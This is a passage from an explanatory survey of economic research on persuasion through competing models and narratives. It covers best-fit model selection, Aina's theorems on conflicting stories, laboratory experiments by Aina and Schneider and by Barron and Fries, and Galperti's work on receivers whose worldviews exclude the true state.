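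Schwartzstein and Sunderam call someone who argues like this a strategic truthteller. In the entrepreneur example, the best-fitting model that leads to the correct belief makes the record 29 times as probable as the true model does. A sender competing with the true model could raise the investor's estimate to 99%, but only to 76% when competing with this one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that a climate scientist may be at a disadvantage if she feels obliged to point out that some short-term variation in temperature is just noise, because an audience will find it more compelling to hear that the variation was inevitable.

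The adviser's tactic can backfire when more data arrive. Under her model, a good fund never has a low year. If next year's returns are low and Pat still uses her model, he will become certain that the fund is bad, whereas the true model would leave his belief at 20%.

These results depend on Pat's willingness to entertain any model. In an example with a restricted set of models, Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition moves beliefs only part of the way towards the prior. Competition can also make people overreact to data that have only one interpretation. Suppose a company's latest earnings are clearly bad news, but its recent price swings, correctly interpreted, are good news. If rival senders explain away the price swings, investors will react only to the earnings and become too pessimistic.

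### Why private messages persuade better

A sender addressing several people can compete with herself, as the broker does when Pat and Oscar hear the same pitch. Oscar accepts only a model in which at least 40% of bad funds have high years, while Pat invests only if at most 25% do, so no single model meets both conditions.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's Proposition 5 gives the general condition for an optimist and a pessimist who both need a belief of 50% to invest. Neither would invest without persuasion, and the sender could persuade either one alone. She can persuade both in public exactly when:

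(f − p) ÷ (1 − p) ≤ q ÷ (1 − q)

Here p is the optimist's prior, f is the fit of his default model, and q is the pessimist's prior. The left side is the smallest share of bad funds with high years that the optimist will accept. The right side is the largest share at which the pessimist still invests. For Oscar and Pat, the two sides are 0.40 and 0.25, so the condition fails. If Oscar's default model had a fit of 55%, both sides would be 0.25 and one public message would be enough. One message is also enough whenever the optimist and the pessimist share a prior or a default model.

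The broker gains nothing by announcing both models and letting each man choose. Under Pat's prior, the model meant for Oscar has a fit of 52% and the model meant for Pat has a fit of 40%, so Pat would adopt Oscar's model and keep his money. The broker can prevent this by talking to Pat privately, so that he never hears Oscar's model.

### Conflicting stories told in advance

Aina studies a sender who has to speak before she knows what signal the receiver will see. The sender may be a politician campaigning before the votes are in, or a financial adviser who doesn't know what her client has experienced in the market. She can offer any number of models, but never needs more than one for each possible signal. When the signal arrives, the receiver adopts whichever offered model fits it best. In the basic version, he has no default model.

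If the sender offers only one model, the receiver's posteriors are Bayes-consistent: his prior is a weighted average of his posteriors, with positive weights. If the sender offers several models, the posteriors need not be Bayes-consistent.

Aina's example is an election in which a candidate called Bob is running. The state is whether Bob is the legitimate winner, and the signal is whether officials report him as the winner. Voters hear two models before the result:

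- The count is fair. If Bob has really won, officials report a win with probability 99%. If he has really lost, they report a win with probability 1%.
- The count is rigged against Bob. If he has really won, officials report a win with probability only 1%. If he has really lost, they count at random and report a win with probability 50%.

The table shows which model voters adopt, depending on how likely they thought a genuine victory for Bob was beforehand.

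| Prior that Bob wins | Reported result | Fit of "fair" | Fit of "rigged" | Model adopted | Belief that Bob really won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Bob wins | 70% | 16% | Fair | 99.6% |
| 70% | Bob loses | 30% | 84% | Rigged | 82% |
| 30% | Bob wins | 30% | 35% | Rigged | 0.8% |
| 30% | Bob loses | 70% | 65% | Fair | 0.4% |

Whatever officials report, voters become more convinced of the result they expected, whether that was a win or a loss for Bob. The posteriors of 99.6% and 82% are not Bayes-consistent, because no weighted average of them equals 70%. A Bayesian who gave each model a prior probability and weighed both could never hold them.

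The two models conflict because a reported win is evidence for Bob under one and against him under the other. There are only two possible reports, so a model that fits one better than its rival must fit the other worse. Each voter therefore uses one model for a win and the other for a loss. Voters who started above one third use the fair model for a win, and those who started below it use the rigged model. Aina proves that every pair of conflicting models has such a threshold when there are two states and two signals. After any signal, the beliefs of receivers on opposite sides of the threshold move further apart.

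In this account, people favour what they already believed because they judge models by fit, not because they misread evidence or want a particular answer. *Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2025) reports that laboratory participants who faced competing models often became more certain of a state regardless of the data.

Aina compares the example with the 2020 American presidential election. Donald Trump claimed during the campaign that the vote might be rigged, and no evidence of widespread fraud emerged. In late October, 85% of Republicans expected him to win, while 73% of Democrats expected Joe Biden to win. According to polls that Persily and Stewart collected in *The Miracle and Tragedy of the 2020 US Election* (2021), Democrats were 11 percentage points more likely than Republicans before the result to trust that officials would count their own vote accurately. After the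 result, the gap was 52 points. Republicans were also much less confident in their state's count where Trump had narrowly lost than where he had narrowly won.

Aina presents this only as suggestive evidence. Supporters of the losing side also distrusted the count after earlier elections, though less, and wishful thinking could produce the same pattern. Democrats' confidence hardly depended on who had narrowly won their state. Aina explains this by assuming that they dismissed the fraud claims because these came mostly from the right, but the receivers in her theory judge a model only by its fit.

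### How far conflicting stories can reach

The sender can't produce every combination of posteriors, because a story she designs for one signal may also be the best-fitting story for another. Aina's Theorem 1 shows that she can produce a set of posteriors, one for each signal, if and only if the harmonic mean of the movements from the prior to these posteriors is no greater than the number of signals.

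The harmonic mean of N numbers is N divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so with N signals the condition is the same as:

sum over all signals of (1 ÷ movement) ≥ 1

Each term in this sum is the highest fit a model can have while leading to the desired posterior. The sender therefore succeeds exactly when these terms add up to at least 1.

The sender fails if the highest fits that her models can achieve, each on the signal it was designed for, add up to less than 1. The probabilities that any one of her models assigns to the signals add up to 1, so that model must assign some signal a higher probability than the model designed for that signal can. When that signal occurs, the receiver would reject the model she wanted him to adopt.

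If the fits add up to at least 1, the sender can tailor one model to each signal. She gives each model the highest possible fit to its own signal, which leaves as little probability as possible for the other signals. She spreads this remainder over them in proportion to the highest fits of the models designed for them. Aina calls this maximal overfitting. The condition guarantees that no model fits another signal better than the model designed for that signal.

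The theorem shows that Bob's party could have done much better with the voters who started at 30%. Two stories with a fit of 50% each would raise their belief to 60% after either result. In one story, officials always report a win if Bob has won, and in the other they always report a loss if he has won. In each story, they also make that same report in 2 out of 7 cases where he has lost. The party could instead make these voters certain of Bob's victory after one result, but that would take 30% of the total fit, so the story for the other result would need a fit of 70%. Their belief after that result could be no higher than 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 43%.

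Proposition 2 identifies the receivers whom a sender can persuade of anything. Every combination of posteriors is within reach exactly when:

smallest prior probability of any state ≥ 1 ÷ number of signals

The hardest task is to make a receiver certain of the state he considered least likely, whatever signal he sees. The highest fit a model can then have for each signal equals that state's prior, so the sender can succeed only if the prior times the number of signals is at least 1. In a two-way election with two possible reports, she can do this only to voters who started at exactly 50%. With four possible reports, she can do it to anyone who started between 25% and 75%. More signals help the sender because each model can spread its remaining probability over more of them. If there are fewer signals than states, she can never produce every combination of beliefs, since the smallest prior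 can't exceed 1 divided by the number of states.

A signal that never occurs can serve the same purpose. Aina's Proposition 5 shows that if the sender convinces the receiver that one extra signal is possible, she can produce any posteriors after the real signals. Suppose Bob's party tells voters that the authorities will annul the election if he has really lost, and will otherwise let it stand and report a win or a loss at random. If voters believe this, either reported result will convince them that Bob won, even if they initially gave him a 30% chance.

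In this example, one model is enough. The three posteriors are 100% after a reported win, 100% after a reported loss and 0% after an annulment, and with weights of 15%, 15% and 70% they average to the prior. The voters' beliefs are Bayes-consistent even though an annulment, the only result that would lower them, never happens.

### What it costs to speak first

A sender who knows the signal can offer a single model tailored to it, with no others competing. If the receiver has no default model, the sender can then lead him to any posterior. Aina measures what the sender loses by committing in advance as the difference between her expected gain when she knows the signal and her expected gain when she doesn't.

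Her example is a financial adviser whose commission rises as clients grow more confident that the market will go up. Each client has a good or bad impression of the market's past, which the adviser can't observe. She tells them extreme versions of two familiar stories. In one, past gains always lead to further gains and past losses to further losses. In the other, the market always reverses. Clients who start out 70% confident of a rise adopt the first story if their impression is good and the second if it is bad. Either way, they become certain that the market will rise, so the adviser is no worse off for committing in advance.

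If the clients start at 30%, the same two stories make all of them certain that the market will fall. The adviser can do better with different stories, but she can make only one group certain of a rise, and the other group's belief in a rise can then reach only 43%. She expects 55% of clients to have a bad impression, so she chooses stories that make that group certain. The average belief is then 0.55 × 100% + 0.45 × 43%, or 74%. If she knew each client's impression, the average would be 100%, so committing costs her 26% of the largest possible commission. The paper prints 74% as the cost, but by its own definition that is the share she keeps. Aina suggests that the same measure can show how much a sender gains from microtargeting, or tailoring advertisements to individuals.

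This disadvantage disappears if the receiver has a default model. Each posterior must then satisfy Schwartzstein and Sunderam's limit for a sender who knows the signal, which requires its highest fit to be at least the default's fit to that signal. The default's fits add up to 1, so the highest fits add up to at least 1 and the condition in Theorem 1 holds automatically. The sender still has to choose her models carefully because, with more than two signals, the models that would work best one at a time may interfere with each other when she offers them together.

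A default model can protect voters from Bob's party. A reported loss has a fit of 70% under the fair model, so if the voters who started at 30% already use that model, no story can raise their belief above 43%, even one that invents an annulment.

But a sender can still divide people who share a default model. Aina illustrates this with the tobacco and oil companies that cast doubt on scientific findings. Suppose everyone initially believes that studies of whether smoking causes cancer are right 99% of the time. A lobby then claims that studies would find a link only half the time if it were real, and 70% of the time if it were not, because scientists go looking for one. When a study finds a link, people who initially thought there was a 30% chance that smoking causes cancer adopt the lobby's model, and their belief falls to 23% instead of rising to 98%. When a study finds no link, people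 who started at 70% adopt it, and their belief rises to 80% instead of falling to 2%. The lobby's model keeps doubters doubtful but also makes believers harder to discourage, which helps the lobby if it wants to prolong the controversy.

The sender and the receiver can be the same person at different times. A student might be 70% sure that she is able and face a task that costs 4 when she does it and pays 10 later if she is able. With the discount rates in Aina's example, she thinks beforehand that the task is worth doing if her belief is at least 40%, but when the time comes she will require 51%. A bad grade that is right 75% of the time would lower her belief to 44%, and she would give up. If she has left open the possibility that grades are pure luck, she will adopt that model after a bad grade, because it gives a bad grade a probability of 50%, compared with 40% under the model in which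 grades measure ability. Her belief then stays at 70% and she carries on. After a good grade, the model in which grades measure ability fits better, and her belief rises to 88%.

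## How people choose between models

The last two sections assumed that a receiver adopts whichever model fits the data best and ignores the rest. Economists have proposed other rules, and how far a sender can move a receiver's beliefs depends on which rule the receiver follows. In experiments, choosing the best-fitting model is the most common rule, but it accounts for only about a third of the beliefs people state.

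### Choosing one model or averaging several

Suppose a receiver has heard several models. Under each one, Bayes' rule gives a probability for the state, and we can write his overall belief as a weighted average of these probabilities:

belief = sum over all models of weight × P(state | signal, model)

The weights add up to 1. Three rules differ only in how the receiver sets them:

| Rule | Weight of each model |
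|---|---|
| Best-fit selection | 1 for the model with the highest fit, 0 for the others |
| Bayesian weighting | P(model) × fit ÷ sum over all models of P(model) × fit |
| One-stage updating | P(model) |

A Bayesian uses the signal to update both how likely the state is under each model and how likely each model is to be right. A one-stage updater makes only the first update. He works out what the signal would mean under each model, then averages the answers using P(model), the probability he gave each model before seeing the signal. Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer assumed this rule in a 2008 theory of persuasion. Aina and Schneider point out that it is the opposite mistake to best-fit selection, in which the receiver treats a slight difference in fit as decisive.

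Suppose the fund has a high year and the broker claims that high returns prove it is good. If Pat chooses the model that fits better, he keeps his own and puts the chance that the fund is good at 43%. If he is a Bayesian who gave both models equal probability beforehand, he ends at 64%. If he is a one-stage updater, he gives her model half the weight however badly it fits, and ends at 71%, midway between 43% and the 100% that her model implies.

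The broker does not need to know which of these rules Pat follows. She can offer the model that would move a best-fit selector to 57%. Because this model fits exactly as well as his default, a Bayesian and a one-stage updater would both weight 43% and 57% equally and arrive at 50%, which is just enough for Pat to invest.

### Choosing the model that settles the decision

All three rules ignore what the receiver plans to do with his belief. Yang (2023), in *A Criterion of Model Decisiveness*, starts from psychological research showing that people dislike indecision, and proposes that they adopt the model that leaves them least unsure how to act. He measures the doubt that remains under a model as:

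residual uncertainty = sum over all states of P(state | signal, model) × best payoff in that state − expected payoff of the best single action

A model's residual uncertainty is the most that a receiver who believed the model would pay to learn the state before acting. The most decisive model is the one with the lowest residual uncertainty.

In Yang's example, a manager is considering a candidate who has an excellent track record but did badly in the interview. Before weighing this evidence, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the candidate is productive. That probability rises to 80% if she believes only the track record matters, falls to 20% if she believes only the interview matters, and stays at 50% if she believes both matter equally. In a growing firm, hiring a productive candidate gains 4 and hiring an unproductive one loses 1. In a shrinking firm, the gain is 1 and the loss is 4.

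| Model | Probability that the candidate is productive | Residual uncertainty in a growing firm | Residual uncertainty in a shrinking firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the track record matters | 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both matter equally | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the interview matters | 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The manager of the growing firm trusts the track record and hires the candidate, while the manager of the shrinking firm trusts the interview and doesn't. They have the same data and the same three models, but they reach opposite views because they had different reasons to lean one way at the start. Neither adopts the balanced model. Yang proves that an average of two models can never be more decisive than both of them, so a sender who honestly reports that the truth lies in between is at a disadvantage.

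A sender who exaggerates has almost unlimited power over such a receiver. Yang acknowledges as a shortcoming that a receiver willing to consider every possible model always adopts one that removes all doubt, however implausible. Pat would accept the broker's claim that high returns prove the fund is good. Rival advisers neutralize the data under best-fit selection, but they would not do so here, because each would gain by sounding more certain than the other.

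Yang suggests two ways to limit this power. Far-fetched beliefs could carry a penalty, or the receiver could consider only models that fit the data well enough. The second limit would stop the broker. Pat's threshold of 50% implies that he would lose as much from a bad fund as he would gain from a good one, so his residual uncertainty is proportional to the chance that he is making a mistake. If he considers only models that fit at least as well as his default, the broker can raise his belief that the fund is good to at most 57%, which leaves a 43% chance of a mistake, the same as his default. His sceptical friend's model, in which returns are pure luck, leaves only a 20% chance that he is wrong to keep his money, so he would side with the friend.

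### Checking a model against known frequencies

Ispano (2023), in *The perils of a coherent narrative*, studies a receiver who knows how often each state and each signal occurs, but not how the two are related. An inexperienced investor might know how many funds are good and how many have high years without knowing whether the good ones are the ones with high years. This receiver accepts any model that satisfies the following condition for every signal:

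sum over all states of P(signal | state, model) × P(state) = known frequency of the signal

The left side is the model's fit, so a model can fail by fitting too well. The claim that every fund has a high year would fail this way.

If the sender speaks after the data are in, this test leaves her as much power as best-fit selection does when the receiver's default has the right frequencies, so Pat's ceiling is still 57%. She is more restricted if she speaks before the data arrive, because she must commit to a single model that covers every signal. The averaging rule then prevents her from raising the receiver's belief after every signal, which the sender in Aina's theory can do by offering several models.

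This restriction can hurt the receiver. Suppose an investor has a prior of 40% that the fund is good, and Pat's default model is correct. Then 45% of funds have a high year and 55% have a low one. If she used the correct model, she would invest only after a high year and make the right decision 75% of the time.

A broker who speaks after the returns are known can persuade an investor to invest whether they are high or low, so she is right only when the fund is good, which is 40% of the time. A broker who has to speak beforehand can get her to invest after high returns or after low returns, but not both. He does best to pick the more common outcome, so he tells her that low returns are a sign of a good fund. She then invests after low returns but not after high ones, and is right only 25% of the time.

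Because of this result, Ispano doubts that people check only frequencies. He thinks such a story would sound unrealistic even to someone of limited rationality, and suggests that people who know which news is favourable may reject any model that treats favourable news as unfavourable, or the reverse.

The table compares the highest belief the broker can produce in Pat under each rule, if Pat will consider any model the rule allows. After very high returns, Pat's default model has a fit of only 7%, but it still gives him a belief of 43%.

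| Rule | Highest belief after a high year | Highest belief after a very high year |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fit selection | 57% | 100% |
| Bayesian weighting | 64% | 85% |
| One-stage updating | 71% | 71% |
| Decisiveness | 100% | 100% |
| Known frequencies | 57% | 100% |

No rule protects Pat best in both cases.

### An experiment with bags and balls

Aina and Schneider ran three experiments, with 1,478 participants in all, to find out which rules people follow. The main one took place online in April 2024 with 300 American adults. A computer picked one of two bags, A or B, at random. Each bag held six balls, some purple and some orange, and one ball was drawn from the chosen bag. The state was the chosen bag, and the signal was the ball's colour.

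Two "robots" represented the models. Each proposed how many purple and orange balls to put in each bag, and the computer chose one of the robots at random to fill them. Participants saw both proposals and the colour of the ball drawn, but not which robot or bag the computer had chosen. They then used a slider to state the probability that the ball came from bag A.

The screen also showed the correct probability of bag A under each robot's proposal, so participants did not have to apply Bayes' rule to either model. Aina and Schneider could therefore work out from each answer how much weight a participant had given to each model. Every participant completed seven of these tasks, after four practice tasks with a single robot. They earned $6, plus a possible $2 bonus that depended on the accuracy of one randomly selected answer.

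In one task, the first robot put one purple ball in bag A and three in bag B, while the second put five in A and one in B. These are the answers that each rule implies:

| | Probability of bag A after a purple ball | Probability of bag A after an orange ball |
|---|---|---|
| First robot's model | 25% (fit 33%) | 63% (fit 67%) |
| Second robot's model | 83% (fit 50%) | 17% (fit 50%) |
| Best-fit selection | 83% | 63% |
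| One-stage updating | 54% | 40% |
| Bayesian weighting | 60% | 43% |

The two proposals contain ten purple balls in total, six of them in bag A, so after a purple ball is drawn, the Bayesian probability of bag A is 60%.

Few participants gave this answer. Across all the tasks, 33% of stated beliefs were within two percentage points of the best-fitting model's prediction and 12% were that close to the worst-fitting model's. One-stage updating accounted for 18% and Bayes' rule for 8%. Most of the remaining answers fell between the two models' predictions.

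The average answer was only about five percentage points from the Bayesian one, because people went too far in opposite directions and their errors cancelled out. A researcher who looked only at averages could have missed this pattern and concluded that people weigh models almost correctly.

People mostly kept to one rule, and 40% used the same rule in all seven tasks. Three quarters of that group relied on a single model each time. Aina and Schneider attribute most choices of the worst-fitting model to mistakes in judging fit. Some participants saw the same robots and the same colour of ball twice. Of those who relied on a single model both times, 16% switched to the other model the second time, which implies that people picked a model they did not intend to about 9% of the time. Allowing for such mistakes, Aina and Schneider estimate that 73% of the participants who relied on single models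 were trying to choose the best-fitting one.

They also tested whether participants preferred the model whose prediction was closest to certainty, an idea they took from Yang. Once they accounted for fit, closeness to certainty made no difference to which model people chose. The result does not refute Yang's theory, because in his theory the decision people face determines which model is attractive, and participants had no decision to make after stating their beliefs.

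### Becoming more certain whatever happens

In the example above, a best-fit selector becomes more confident of bag A whichever colour of ball he sees. His posteriors of 83% and 63% are not Bayes-consistent, because both are above his prior of 50%. Aina and Schneider could check for this inconsistency directly when a participant faced the same pair of robots twice and saw a different colour each time. They collected 300 such pairs of answers from 220 people.

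Half of the pairs of answers were not Bayes-consistent. In 41% of all pairs, both answers moved in the direction that best-fit selection implies, and in 9% both moved in the opposite direction. Participants had no reason to prefer one bag over the other, so wishful thinking cannot explain the result.

Careless answers could produce some of these inconsistent pairs of posteriors, so in a later experiment Aina and Schneider used new pairs of robots that agreed on the direction in which a colour should change the participant's belief but disagreed on how much. The correct answers stayed the same. Carelessness could still produce inconsistent posteriors with these robots, but best-fit selection could not. The share of inconsistent pairs fell from 55% to 9%, which is strong evidence that most of the original inconsistent pairs came from how people weighed conflicting models.

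In the main experiment, a third of all answers moved in the opposite direction from the one Bayes' rule required. A researcher who assumed that participants had only one model in mind would normally misread these answers as confusion or inattention.

### Changing the conditions

Aina and Schneider tested four changes to the task in two experiments, one with 592 people in February 2025 and one with 586 in December 2025. Each experiment also included a group that did the original task. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched each rule, a stricter standard than the two-percentage-point margin used above.

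| Condition | Best-fitting model | Worst-fitting model | One-stage updating | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task, February 2025 | 36% | 11% | 9% | 1% |
| No stated probabilities for the robots | 37% | 8% | 9% | 1% |
| Predictions hidden until requested | 39% | 10% | 12% | 2% |
| Original task, December 2025 | 42% | 7% | 9% | 2% |
| Robots that agree on the direction | 38% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
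| Three robots | 28% | 4% | 15% | 7% |

Outside the laboratory, people rarely know in advance how likely each model is to be right. Behaviour hardly changed when Aina and Schneider did not tell participants that each robot was equally likely to be right. It also hardly changed when participants had to press a key five times to see each robot's prediction. Participants revealed both predictions in 84% of tasks, so people who rely on one model have usually looked at the other too.

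Adding a third robot had a larger effect. Participants still chose the best-fitting model most often, but its share fell by a third. In one of the two tasks in this condition, the new robot proposed the average of the other two models, which predicted the correct Bayesian answer. An average of two models can never be the best-fitting one, because its fit is the average of their fits. Seeing the correct answer did not persuade most participants. Across both tasks, they chose the middle model about 10% of the time and the best-fitting one almost three times as often.

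Among participants in the main experiment who consistently followed one rule, those who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short questions with tempting wrong answers, were less likely to rely on a single model. The probability fell by about 11 percentage points with each additional correct answer, after adjusting for other characteristics. People who consistently gave the Bayesian answer typically took more than three times as long as those who relied on one model.

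People seem to rely on a single model partly to save effort. According to Aina and Schneider, Musolff and Zimmermann's 2025 paper *Model uncertainty* supports this view by showing that people do so more often when the calculations are more complex. In experiments with causal graphs, however, people have averaged the models they hear.

### Advisers who want to be believed

Barron and Fries ran an experiment that closely follows Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory. Its senders, unlike robots, have something to gain from a participant's answer. An adviser and an investor both see whether a hypothetical company succeeded or failed in each of the past ten years. They know that the company changed its chief executive once, and that its chance of success was constant under each chief executive. The investor has to estimate the chance of success under the new one.

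The adviser sends the investor a message giving the year of the change and the chances of success before and after it. She is free to lie. Some advisers earn more if the investor is optimistic, some if he is pessimistic and some if he is accurate, and the investor does not know which kind he has. In one condition the adviser knows the true answers, and in the other she knows only what the investor knows. In the second condition the investor is aware of this, so she can influence him only by interpreting the record.

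The investor cares only about the last part of the message, but the adviser can use the other parts to make it convincing. In an example adapted from Barron and Fries, a company succeeds in one of its first three years, all of the next three and two of the last four. Under the true model, a new chief executive arrived after year 6, and the chance of success fell from 66% to 50%. The adviser wants the investor to believe that the chance is now 72%. If she changes only that number, the record is about a third less probable under her model than under the true one. But she can also say that the new chief executive arrived after year 3 and that the chance of success before then was 33%. The three good years then fall under the new chief executive, and the record is 1.6 times as probable as under the true model.

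Advisers shifted their claims in the direction that paid them, then adjusted the rest of the story to fit the record. When Barron and Fries made an adviser compete with another story, she exaggerated less and told a better-fitting story as the rival story's fit improved, as the trade-off between fit and movement predicts.

Investors' beliefs moved in the direction the advisers wanted, even when the advisers knew nothing that the investors didn't. Investors whose adviser had a conflict of interest ended up further from the truth than those whose adviser was paid for accuracy. The shift was modest. *Narrative Persuasion 3* (Barron and Fries, 2025), a plan for a follow-up experiment, puts the earlier level of persuasion at 4.8 percentage points when advisers and investors had the same information.

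Better-fitting stories also persuaded investors more. Advisers with such stories might have differed in some other way, so Barron and Fries varied the fit themselves. Making a story fit worse made investors less likely to believe it. In another treatment, they asked investors for their beliefs before the message arrived. Those beliefs moved further towards the adviser's claim when her story fitted better. But investors sometimes preferred a story that fitted slightly worse, and advisers seem to have allowed for this when they composed their messages.

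In one task, investors saw the true account of the company alongside an adviser's account and had to say which was closer to the truth. They chose the adviser's 49% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. This shows that investors could not recognise the truth, but it does not show that they were judging by fit. The evidence for that comes from the treatments in which Barron and Fries varied the fit.

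### Attempts to protect investors

Barron and Fries tried three interventions, each changing one feature of the setting in which investors made their choice. None brought the average investor closer to the truth.

Their 2025 plan describes two protections in more detail, both for the condition in which the adviser and investor have the same information. One discloses the adviser's incentives to the investor in every round. The other adds a warning that advisers with a conflict of interest may slant their messages, and a reminder that advisers know nothing the investor doesn't. The plan was written before there were any results and called for 720 participants, with 90 advisers and 90 investors in each of four groups.

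An experiment of this size can miss a useful protection. Barron and Fries calculated that it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in persuasion of 2.7 percentage points, more than half of the original 4.8 points. A warning that reduced persuasion by a quarter would probably go undetected. They planned groups of the same size as in most of their earlier treatments, so the treatments that appeared to fail may also have had modest benefits. Those earlier results are better evidence that no intervention came close to eliminating persuasion than that none had any effect.

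### From the laboratory to everyday persuasion

Aina and Schneider deliberately left out the sender so that distrust would not affect how people weighed the models. Their participants knew that one of the two robots was right and that neither had anything to gain. A voter who hears that an election is rigged knows neither. Barron and Fries's results suggest that people can be persuaded even when they know the speaker may have a motive, but their advisers could vary only three numbers within a structure that everyone knew to be true, whereas a real sender can also dispute the structure.

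Fit was also unusually easy to judge in the bag experiment, because the better-fitting model was the one with more balls of the colour the computer had drawn. By contrast, few people could say how probable a reported defeat would be if officials were rigging the count. Barron and Fries's investors had a harder task, because they had to compare a story with ten years of results. They still responded to fit, but less reliably than the theory assumes.

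In the bag experiment, coloured pins marked the models' predictions on the slider. The pins gave participants convenient places to stop, which may have inflated the total share of answers that relied on a single model. But convenience can't explain why participants stopped at the better-fitting model's pin almost three times as often as at the other one.

Participants in both experiments knew nothing about the subject beforehand. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, people are easiest to mislead about unfamiliar subjects, so the same messages might have less effect on someone who has followed a company for years. Personal interest could make messages more effective. Aina and Schneider suggest that people with something at stake may prefer the model with the most hopeful prediction. A candidate's supporters may then call a lost election rigged because that explains the result or because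 they wanted to win. The bag experiment shows that the first reason can be enough, but it doesn't measure how much each reason contributes among real voters.

Participants in the bag experiment also judged the models after a single draw. Someone who follows a fund or a politician receives new data for years. Aina and Schneider leave open whether people then judge each model on all the data, give more weight to the latest news, or stay with the first model they adopted.

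## Raising a hypothesis the receiver had not considered

Everyone in the bag experiment knew that the ball had come from bag A or bag B. Outside the laboratory, a receiver's worldview may leave out the true state. A sender who knows of that state can tell the receiver about it or exploit the receiver's ignorance.

### Where Bayes' rule gives no answer

The judge in Galperti's courtroom example is sure that the damage is either $0 or $2. If an investigation proves that it is $3, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, so it allows any posterior, even certainty that the damage is $2, which the investigation has just disproved. A simulated person with a fixed list of hypotheses could not respond.

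The rule still works if the evidence is compatible with at least one state the judge considers possible. Suppose an investigation gives the same result for damage of $1 and $2. His prior for $1 is zero, so he concludes that the damage is $2. A lawyer can hide a state from him this way even if she has to report every result in full.

### A judge with a second worldview

Galperti completes the theory by giving the receiver a second prior. The sender first commits to an investigation. She and the receiver agree on how likely each result is in each state, and disagree only about how likely the states are. If the result is compatible with the receiver's worldview, he updates his original prior by Bayes' rule. If it rules out every state in his worldview, he switches to the second prior, which covers all the states, and updates that.

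The receiver keeps his worldview until the evidence rules it out. Galperti argues that inconclusive evidence gives the receiver no objective reason to doubt his worldview. Galperti also cites research on confirmatory bias, the tendency to read ambiguous evidence as support for what one already thinks.

Because of this reluctance, the lawyer can't persuade the judge to give weight to both worldviews at once. After any result, he believes either that the damage is $0 or $2, or that it is $1 or $3. She also can't disprove his worldview, that the damage is $0 or $2, when it is true. She thinks there is a 50% chance that it is, so he will keep it at least half the time, whatever she investigates. But she can make sure that he always keeps it, by designing the investigation so that every result is compatible with $0 or $2.

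Suppose the lawyer has 100 such cases and her prior is correct. The damage is $0 in 35 of them, $1 in 40, $2 in 15 and $3 in 10. The judge's second prior is the same as hers. He orders a refund equal to the damage he thinks most likely and settles ties in the lawyer's favour, and she wants the highest average refund. Without an investigation, he would order nothing. The following investigation gets her the most:

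| Result | Cases that produce it | What the judge believes | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 with $0 | Certainly $0 | $0 |
| B | 15 with $0, 30 with $1, 15 with $2 | $0 or $2, equally likely | $2 |
| C | 10 with $1, 10 with $3 | $1 or $3, equally likely | $3 |

The average refund is (60 × $2 + 20 × $3) ÷ 100, or $1.80. Half of the cases behind result B have damage of $1, but the judge ignores this possibility and sees an even chance of $0 or $2. Result C is impossible in his worldview, so he abandons that worldview when he sees C.

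The lawyer does best by overturning the judge's worldview in some cases and exploiting it in others. If she always hid the $1 and $3 cases, which she could do by moving the cases behind result C to result B, the average refund would fall to $1.60. If she never hid them, the average would be at most $1.50.

Galperti's own solution gives the hidden $1 cases a separate result, which also appears on rare occasions when the damage is $2. This brings the average as close to $1.80 as she likes. When she sees the separate result, she is almost certain that the damage is $1, while the judge is certain that it is $2.

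### When it pays to overturn a worldview

To decide whether to overturn the judge's worldview, the lawyer needs to know what she could get by leaving it alone. For each state that the receiver excludes, Galperti calculates a concealment payoff, which is the most the sender can get in that state from any action she could lead the receiver to take without changing his worldview. The concealment payoff is $2 whether the damage is $1 or $3, because the judge will never order more than $2 while he believes the damage is either $0 or $2.

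The sender should sometimes overturn the worldview if and only if there is some evidence against it for which:

expected payoff after the surprise > sum over excluded states of P(state | evidence) × concealment payoff

The probabilities here are the sender's own. Proof of $3 damage satisfies the condition because it gets the lawyer $3 instead of $2. If $3 damage were impossible, she could get at most a $1 refund by contradicting the judge, so she would always conceal the $1 cases.

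Galperti also shows which states the sender will conceal. The sender never conceals a state if proving it would get her at least as much, so the lawyer never hides a $3 case. Sometimes she also chooses not to conceal a state that would get her less if proved. For example, the lawyer gets less by proving damage of $1 than by concealing it, but she still assigns ten $1 cases to result C because this doubles the number of $3 refunds. She would conceal every $1 case if she had nothing to gain by leaving the judge unsure which of the excluded states was true.

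A sender who corrects someone's worldview may therefore still mislead him. After result C, the judge correctly concludes that his old view was wrong, but he orders too large a refund half the time.

Another of Galperti's examples concerns a lobbyist and a politician. Suppose the politician sets a policy equal to the value he expects some quantity to have, and he is sure that it is between 3 and 5. The lobbyist knows that it could be much lower or higher, and always wants the policy to be 2 below the true value. Her loss is the square of the gap between the policy and what she wants. If the true value is 6, she wants a policy of 4. She can get it by leaving him sure that the value is between 3 and 5, but if she told him the truth, he would choose 6. If the true value is 10, she wants 8. The highest policy she can get by concealing the truth is 5, so she reveals it and he chooses 10, which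 is closer to 8. She conceals values moderately above his range and reveals the extreme ones.

Having a richer understanding of the world than the receiver does not always help the sender. If the judge had shared the lawyer's prior from the start, the lawyer could have combined each $3 case with one $0 case and one $1 case, and each $2 case in the same way. The average refund would have been $2.05. She would therefore like to change his worldview before she investigates, but an investigation can only produce evidence about which state is true. Galperti, who makes this point with a different example, suggests that arguments about a theory's internal consistency might change a worldview directly, which would be a separate kind of persuasion.

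### Very unlikely is different from impossible

Galperti shows with an example that giving every excluded state a tiny probability, so that Bayes' rule always applies, changes what the sender can do.

A receiver can bet on either of two states or play safe, and he plays safe if he thinks the probability of the second state is between one third and two thirds. The sender gains 1 if he plays safe, gets nothing if he bets on the first state and loses 1 if he bets on the second. She thinks the two states are equally likely, but he gives the second only a 1% chance. She can order a test that is always positive in the second state and is positive 2% of the time in the first. A positive result raises his probability for the second state to 34%, so he plays safe. She thinks there is a 51% chance of this result.

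If his prior were one in a million, she would need a more accurate test, but it would still work about half the time. If his prior were exactly zero, no test would work. He would dismiss a positive result from an imperfect test as a false alarm. A perfect test would make him certain of the second state, so he would bet on it and she would lose.

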